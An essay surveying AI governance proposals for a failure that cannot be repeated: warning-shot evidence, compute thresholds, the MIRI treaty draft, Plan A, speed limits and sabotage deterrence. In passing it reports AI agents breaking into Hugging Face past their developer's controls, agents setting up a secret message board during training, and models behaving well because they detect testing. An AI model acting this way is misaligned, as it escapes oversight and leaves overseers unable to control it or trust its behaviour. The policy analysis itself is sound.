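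*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested whether a warning partway through a game can rescue cooperation. The 240 participants played in groups of six, much as in Milinski's experiment, and would lose 90 percent of their remaining money if they missed the target. Some groups knew that the target was $120. Others knew only that it was between $0 and $240, and some of these groups unexpectedly received a narrower range halfway through the game.

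| What the group knew | Groups that gave at least $120 |
|---|---|
| The target was $120 | 90% |
| It was between $0 and $240 | 30% |
| The same, later narrowed to $84–$156 | 40% |
| The same, later narrowed to $108–$132 | 70% |

The vaguer warning made little difference. The precise warning clearly increased contributions, but the rise from 30 to 70 percent could be due to chance because there were only ten groups of each kind. Only two of the ten groups that received the precise warning gave the $132 that would have made them completely safe. AI incidents tend to resemble the vaguer warning. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the break-in showed that AI could get past its developer's controls, but not how many generations remained before such a failure would be irreversible.

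That incident is also the best recent test of how people respond. It probably helped persuade AI companies' staff, and later their chief executives, to call for slower development, but it did not persuade the president or lead to a new law that year. The people who already understood the technology changed their positions most, which fits Gwern's point that a warning's effect depends on who interprets it.

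*Warning shots*, another post, argues that nobody should need a disaster before acting on AI. Politicians could wait until after most kinds of accident to do something because their own lives were not at risk, whereas AI threatens them too. The post's best example is that governments understood the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had exploded one. They did, but the United States responded by building the bomb, largely for fear that Germany would build it first.

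Governments generally find it easier to respond to an event than to a forecast, as *Preparing for a warning shot* argues. A warning therefore most helps people who already have a plan. Even Yudkowsky and Soares, who advise against waiting for one, think prepared politicians might use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence. They compare this to how American officials who already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government got their war after the September 11 attacks, which Iraq had not carried out.

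## Designing rules for a failure that cannot be repeated

A warning shot helps most when somebody already has a plan, and several groups have written plans for AI. If the worst failure would leave nobody able to rewrite the rules, those plans need some features that ordinary safety law can do without. Six follow from the difficulties described so far:

1. Act on evidence that falls short of a disaster.
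2. Set limits well below the level at which people suspect the danger begins.
3. Make the builder prove that a system is safe, instead of making a regulator prove that it is dangerous.
4. Have the means of stopping ready before anybody needs them.
5. Keep working if one party stays out or cheats.
6. Say when and how the limits will end.

Each of these costs something. Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject the one-try premise, have much less reason to pay.

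### Acting on evidence short of disaster

A regulator who waits for a catastrophe before acting will be too late if nobody can recover from it. Governments accepted a milder form of this reasoning at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, when they declared that a lack of full scientific certainty did not justify delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage.

The drawback of a cautious rule is false alarms. Suppose 10 in every 100 new models are dangerous, and a test flags 9 of those 10 but also 18 of the 90 safe ones. Two-thirds of the models it flags are then safe. Stopping every flagged model is still well worth it if stopping a model does one unit of harm and a catastrophe does 100. For each new model, the rule does 0.27 units of harm on average, but it prevents 9 units by cutting the chance of catastrophe from 10 percent to 1 percent. The rule might still lose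 support while it was working, because the public would mostly see regulators stopping harmless models and would not see the catastrophes they prevented.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Cass Sunstein makes a more basic objection to precaution. He argues that a strict precautionary principle forbids whatever might do serious harm, and since regulation can do serious harm too, it forbids every option. A cautious drug agency keeps bad drugs off the market, but people die waiting for the good ones. With AI, continuing development might lead to extinction, stopping might leave diseases uncured or let a dictatorship get superintelligence first, and enforcing the stop might produce a tyranny. The principle forbids all of these, so it can't help anyone choose among them.

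Sunstein still supports precaution against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, so long as people also weigh the burdens and new risks that the precautions create. Under this approach, it matters a great deal which harms are reversible. A ten-year delay in finding a cure is a tragedy for those who die waiting, but later patients still benefit from it. A worldwide dictatorship that lasted forever would be about as final as extinction, so anyone proposing a halt has to show that it would not seriously raise the chance of such a dictatorship.

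Delaying advanced AI means that some people die whom it would have saved. Amodei, who wants to slow down, writes that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. About 0.8 percent of the people now alive die each year. If advanced AI would prevent all those deaths, a year's delay would lead to as many deaths among people alive today, on average, as an extra 0.8 percentage points of extinction risk. If it would prevent half of them, the equivalent is 0.4 points. Counting only people alive today, a year's delay is therefore worthwhile for somebody who thinks it would cut the risk by several points, but not for somebody who thinks it would cut the risk by a tenth of a point. The number of deaths also depends on what the rules forbid, since a halt on superintelligence could still allow AI built for medicine.

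### Leaving a margin

Most proposals limit the number of operations a developer may use to train a model, because computing power is easier to measure than ability. Suppose researchers' best guess is that a model becomes dangerous at 10^27 operations, with a standard deviation of one power of ten. Better methods also lower the computing power needed for a given ability. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put the fall at a factor of three each year. The table gives the chance that the danger begins below the limit, so that a permitted model could be dangerous:

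| Limit on training | At the start | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | 16% | 48% | 82% |
| 10^25 operations | 2% | 15% | 46% |
| 10^24 operations | 0.1% | 2% | 14% |

A limit just below the best guess is of little use, and even a wide margin shrinks as methods improve. A wide margin also rules out harmless AI. If the best guess is correct, a limit of 10^24 forbids models that use only a thousandth of the computing power that would make them dangerous.

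### Who has to prove what

When a mistake would be final, it makes more sense to require the builder to show that a new model is safe than to require a regulator to show that it is dangerous. The evidence will often be inconclusive, and a model in doubt would then wait instead of going ahead.

Nobody knows what the proof would look like. A drug company can run a trial on volunteers, and if the drug proves harmful, most of the population never takes it. But an AI model may behave well in a trial because it has detected that it is being tested. A strict demand for proof might therefore amount to a ban, and it would be more honest to call it that. A weak demand would let companies write reassuring reports about their own products. Lifland thinks disputed judgement calls are unavoidable given the current science, but would rather the government made them than the companies.

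### Being ready, and surviving a cheat

Inspectors, cameras in data centres, agreed wording and a legal power to shut down a training run all take time to put in place. If they take 18 months and the clearest warning comes a year before the danger, the warning comes too late. But whoever holds a standing power to switch off computers will be tempted to misuse it. In the summer of 2026 the US government kept two of Anthropic's models off the market for weeks under few published rules. A permanent agency with better tools could punish a company for its politics as easily as for its safety record.

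The rules also have to work when somebody ignores them. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without restraining anyone else, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. Restraining outsiders means denying them chips, imposing sanctions or, as a last resort, using force. No rule can prevent all cheating, so a reasonable aim is for the others to detect it early enough to respond before the cheat has won.

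### Saying how the limits end

Few governments would give up the benefits of advanced AI forever, and a government that sees no lawful way out of an agreement has more reason to look for an unlawful one. In the July workshop paper *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined earlier treaties on weapons and the environment. None set out conditions for ending the whole treaty, and their exit terms mostly covered how a single state could leave.

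Finke assumes that the agreement caps the computing power used in training, so that it can end gradually as the parties raise the cap. The most important test of a condition for raising it is accuracy, meaning that it tracks whether the danger has really fallen. After that, in order, come leaving states enough freedom, being easy to verify, and having worked in earlier treaties. These aims conflict, as the main options show:

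| How the limits end | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| The agreement names no end | Nobody can claim that it is over | The limits may outlast the danger, and states dislike being trapped |
| They expire on a fixed date unless the parties renew them | Easy to verify, with good precedents | Developers can prepare for a rapid restart, whatever the risk |
| A state may leave after an extraordinary event | Leaves states some freedom | Others may reject its reasons, as happened when North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |
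| Experts agree that the risk has fallen | Concerns the actual danger | Governments may disagree with the experts, and companies will try to satisfy the wording without removing the risk |

Finke recommends combining several of these. The limits would hold for a fixed period, during which an organisation founded at the start would work out the conditions for safe development. Those conditions would apply once the period ended. Until then, a state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke bases the four months on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so that members could leave in time to stay ahead if an outsider suddenly began to catch up.

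This is better than a plain expiry date, because cooperation tends to break down just before an end that everyone expects. It also lets people write the conditions later, when they know more. But governments would be agreeing to conditions that nobody had written yet, companies with money at stake would put enormous pressure on the new organisation, and a government that planned to cheat would not give four months' notice.

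### The MIRI agreement

Four proposals show how hard it is to meet all six requirements at once. Scher and colleagues wrote the strictest at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares also work. Their draft of November 2025 has these main terms:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 operations, or train an existing one further with more than 10^23.
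- For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, developers must submit their code and data, use only methods on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Nobody may keep a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building.
- Governments ban research that would make general AI more capable, make training or chips more efficient, or make cheating harder to detect.
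- A council consisting at first of the United States and China runs the agreement, and each can veto the other's proposals.
- Members deny AI chips to countries that stay out. If somebody still works towards superintelligence, they can impose sanctions and then move on to stronger ways of disrupting the project.

The ban on research, the most controversial term, is meant to stop better methods from making dangerous AI possible on ordinary computers. At 40 percent of their top speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations. If methods kept improving threefold a year, after five years the same ability would need 243 times less computing power, and those 16 chips could do the work in about a week. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to keep dangerous AI off those computers.

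The draft does best on early action, margins and the burden of proof. It sets the limit on computing power below what developers had already used. DeepSeek's R1 model, from January 2025, took about four times the permitted amount. One precedent for such a cut is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the great powers scrap dozens of large warships. The draft also presumes that any unauthorised training over the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, so the developer must show otherwise. It allows exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

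However, the draft is weaker now than when it was written. Scher and colleagues wanted to halt AI development before AI could do much of AI research. Once it can, they say, governments must control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones, which requires more intrusive inspection. Claude was already leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026. The draft also relies partly on interviewing researchers, which looked feasible when the leading companies had roughly 5,000 of them, but interviews will reveal less if AI does more of the work.

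The agreement is also harder to enforce against its two main members than against anyone else. Inspectors can visit a suspicious site on 24 hours' notice, but only if the whole council agrees, so the United States or China could block a visit to its own territory. The other would treat the refusal as suspicious, and both would keep using spies and satellites.

Many people would object to the power this gives governments. Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse its records of chips and researchers, but they reply that, without an agreement, one to ten people might end up controlling the first superintelligence. This is a strong reply for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but others would see the agreement as creating a new system of surveillance to prevent something they don't expect to happen soon.

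The draft suggests conditions for lifting the limits, including years of success in alignment research, a consensus that the methods work, and a development project that the whole world can monitor. It is much less clear about who decides whether these conditions have been met. Since the council acts only by consensus, either superpower could keep the limits in place indefinitely.

Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for this did not exist, and a year later it still didn't. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal*, thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely and cooperation on a few of the worst dangers more likely. Voters might accept tighter limits on AI than their leaders will offer. josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, quotes an October poll in which 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast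 and 8 percent said too slowly. But that is far from enough to produce a treaty that could last for decades.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out a plan that would restart AI development instead of stopping it for decades. It takes the form of a story, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. When Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) announced it in July, they called it a recommendation and not a prediction. The writer Scott Alexander, who contributed to it, explains many of the terms in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. In outline:

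- In 2029 the two countries agree to avoid a race. They declare their chips, and everyone stops training new models for a while.
- Chips go into data centres that both sides can audit, and companies publish their research.
- In the early 2030s training resumes under a ceiling on ability, which both countries raise together.
- In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the best human experts and set huge numbers of these AIs to work on alignment.
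- Around 2040, if people are confident that the AIs are aligned, they hand over some powers, such as control of nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows.

Alexander gives several reasons for not simply stopping. Treaties break down over time, and the last START agreement on nuclear weapons expired in 2026. Inspectors would also miss some chips, though the AI Futures Project thinks they could find 98.5 percent and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. Over a few decades, however, better technology might let almost anyone build dangerous AI. *AI 2040* therefore treats a halt as temporary, providing time that somebody has to use. The post *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* quotes the group's view that even a well-run full halt "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so".

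Of the proposals, Plan A best explains how the limits end. It has a target date, and according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, the pause can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. Overall, Kokotajlo thinks people will not solve these problems in time.

The most damaging objection is that the pause would store up a sudden jump. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares the plan to holding back a fire at the city gates while filling the city with wooden buildings. Research into more capable software pauses in about 2030, but the world keeps building chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal broke down, an explosion that would have lasted a year in 2030 would be much shorter:

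| Year the deal fails | Computing power compared with 2030 | Speed of the explosion | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | About two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | About 600 times | Less than a day |

This matters less to people who think an uncontrolled explosion would kill everyone anyway than to people who expect a chip shortage to prevent an explosion, since the plan would remove the shortage.

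Plan A would protect the deal with a threat called mutually assured compute destruction. America would put its data centres in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada, where the rival could easily attack them. Each side's chips would also stop working unless the other kept sending them a coded message. If one side broke the deal, both would lose their data centres.

Forethought doubts that anyone would carry out the threat. By 2040 the United States would have 35 percent of the world's computing power and China 20 percent. If that computing power were destroyed, both would fall back on chips stored since before the deal, and those are split ten to one in America's favour. China would therefore weaken its own position by punishing an American breach, and it would have only days or even hours to decide. Forethought suggests that reliable AI systems might have to make the decision without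 human approval, though many people would find that more frightening than the problem it is meant to solve.

The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that Plan A includes almost no procedure for settling disagreements before it comes to destruction. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning on the job. American regulators think this is dangerous, but Chinese regulators disagree. The president and Xi Jinping bargain, threaten and yell over the phone until Xi agrees to a ban. Governments might hesitate to let their economies depend on calls like that. One of Plan A's writers replied that they had left the procedure open on purpose and would welcome a better one, and that even this arrangement is better than none.

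The same critique objects that inspectors could read most of what people ask AI to do, in a world where AI runs most of the economy. The plan guarantees privacy for at most 100,000 H100s' worth of computing power, while up to 100 billion H100s' worth could run without that guarantee. The plan's defender answered that it would still work with far more private use, and that a secret race would concentrate power even more than the plan would. Both answers may be right, but governments could also adopt the inspections and quietly drop the privacy guarantee.

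If a pause is badly designed, there might be no second attempt. After a collapse, the parties would return to negotiations with more AI chips and stronger reasons to distrust one another. After the Baruch Plan failed, states never again came close to putting atomic energy under a single authority. They did agree on the less ambitious Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, but they had 22 years to negotiate it.

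Forethought would therefore begin with the policy that is easier to reverse, in which governments freeze the building of chips and data centres and let software improve slowly. If that proved wrong, they could allow more chips later, whereas people who had built the data centres would be very reluctant to destroy them. The drawback is that new software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do, and larger models with readable reasoning may be safer than small, clever ones without it. Forethought is unsure which approach is safer. Scher and colleagues would reduce the same risk by phasing in their full agreement.

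Plan A needs an American government that wants it, which the scenario assumes. The AI Futures Project expects strong opposition from the leading AI companies. China may not want the plan either if it thinks it is catching up. Kokotajlo now prefers that the United States adopt its own rules first and then invite China to match them. Lifland hopes that an immediate American pause would also show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If negotiations still failed, he would want the United States to continue AI development as slowly as it could without losing to China.

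### Waiting periods, caps and the bills in Congress

Amodei proposes a US law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and the government could block either step. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve the abilities of later ones. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

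Suppose a new model would make research k times as fast as the old model does. During a wait of W days the company still has the old model, so it loses only part of the time:

delay = W × (1 − 1/k)

This holds as long as the company could not have finished the next model during the wait. If the new model doubles the speed of research, a 90-day wait delays its successor by 45 days. If it makes research ten times as fast, the delay is 81 days. So the rule slows companies most when self-improvement is fastest, which is when people most need the time. Compliance is also fairly easy to check, except for deciding which models count as significantly more capable. A company could avoid the wait by dividing a large improvement into many small ones.

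Lifland forecasts that such a wait would delay the automation of AI research and white-collar work by two to five months, generously assuming that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Those months are worth more to Amodei than to Lifland, who expects alignment to take much longer. The delay would also use up a large part of the American lead over China, unless Chinese developers slowed down too.

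A different kind of rule caps the share of computing power that companies use for research. In Kokotajlo's example, they could use at most 20 percent for research and would use the rest to serve customers. For a company that had been using 60 percent, the cap would cut research computing to a third, but if the company's total computing power doubled every six months, its research computing would return to the earlier level in less than ten months. To keep working, the cap would have to tighten over time or limit the amount instead of the share. Its advantage is that officials can measure computing power without deciding whether a model is safe. Lifland's group prefers such caps for now, while Amodei would rather block models that reach dangerous abilities without matching improvements in safety.

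Neither kind of rule leaves a margin below the danger, because development never stops. They slow the approach to it. Nor do they bind other countries, although a government could offer to tighten its own rules in return for similar ones abroad. They are, however, the closest of the four proposals to becoming law. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compared three proposals from members of Congress in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and all would leave stronger state laws alone. They differ in what else they do:

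- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, has no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would make developers get approval before they release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers pay for harm that their models unintentionally do to outsiders. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

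None of these bills had become law by early December. Schiff's bill puts the burden of proof on the builder, but only at release, and a model can do damage before then. Agents set up the first secret message board during OpenAI's training exercises, and OpenAI had no plans to release some of the models in those exercises. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Amodei's speed limit, but most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed, a long time at the pace of AI development in 2026.

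Anthropic has lobbied for weaker rules than Amodei proposes in his essays. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, the government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent, so the burden of proof would have been on the regulator. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, which Amodei had opposed in his June policy framework unless the federal law was at least as strong as the framework. Anthropic said the draft's wording was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

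### Deterrence by sabotage

The remaining proposal needs no treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate the world with AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, and they think it already describes the situation, because AI projects are easy to attack. A government could start with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs. It could then openly attack the power supply, and finally bomb the data centres.

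To keep this from ending in war, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make clear in advance what they would do at each step, build data centres far from cities and develop ways to inspect one another's projects. They would also keep chips and model weights away from terrorists.

Unlike a treaty, the proposal restrains a country that never signed anything, but the sabotage has to be reliable. In the example of two rivals at a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, rushing alone was worth 80 and waiting together 50.6. If sabotage only returned the rushing country to an ordinary race, worth 48, it would have to succeed 92 percent of the time to make rushing worse than waiting. If it left that country far behind, with a payoff of 16, the required success rate would fall to 46 percent. A country that copied its model's weights to a safe place before the attack might lose very little.

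It is also unclear what would set off an attack. Radar can detect a missile launch, and each side knows that the other has radar. According to the critique of Plan A, the equivalent for AI is a panel of experts who usually disagree. The problem is worse for the plan by Hendrycks and colleagues, which does not depend on rivals admitting inspectors. A nervous government might bomb an ordinary data centre, or a rival might advance in steps too small to provoke an attack. If all the great powers advanced at about the same pace, none would have much reason to attack, but one of them could still lose control of its AI by accident.

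Such a policy doesn't need a vote in Congress or Beijing's consent, so it could be the easiest of the four to adopt. But a threat has to be public to deter anyone, and in the autumn of 2026 the two governments were publicly setting up a hotline.

### How the proposals compare

| | MIRI agreement | Plan A | Waiting periods and caps | Threatened sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts before a disaster | Yes | Yes, if governments agree in time | Yes, but only slows development | Only if a rival notices the danger |
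| Leaves a margin | A large one | A smaller one: it pauses at the level of top human experts | No | No agreed limit |
| Makes the builder prove safety | Yes | Mostly, but governments bargain over doubtful cases | Partly: companies assess the risk and the government can block a model | No |
| Has the means of stopping ready | Not yet: inspectors must first find the chips | Not yet: the monitoring technology needs one or two years | Partly: a company can start to wait at once | Probably, for the great powers |
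| Survives a holdout or a cheat | Partly: either superpower can block an inspection at home | Partly: it allows for hidden chips but depends on a doubtful threat | Not a foreign one | Yes, unless the project is well hidden |
| Says how it ends | Suggests conditions, but either superpower can refuse | Yes: about 2040, or later if alignment takes longer | No, though an agency can change the wait | No |
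| Standing in December 2026 | The political will is missing | A published plan; Kokotajlo now wants US rules first | One draft bill would allow speed limits; nothing has passed | Needs no law; the governments are discussing a hotline instead |
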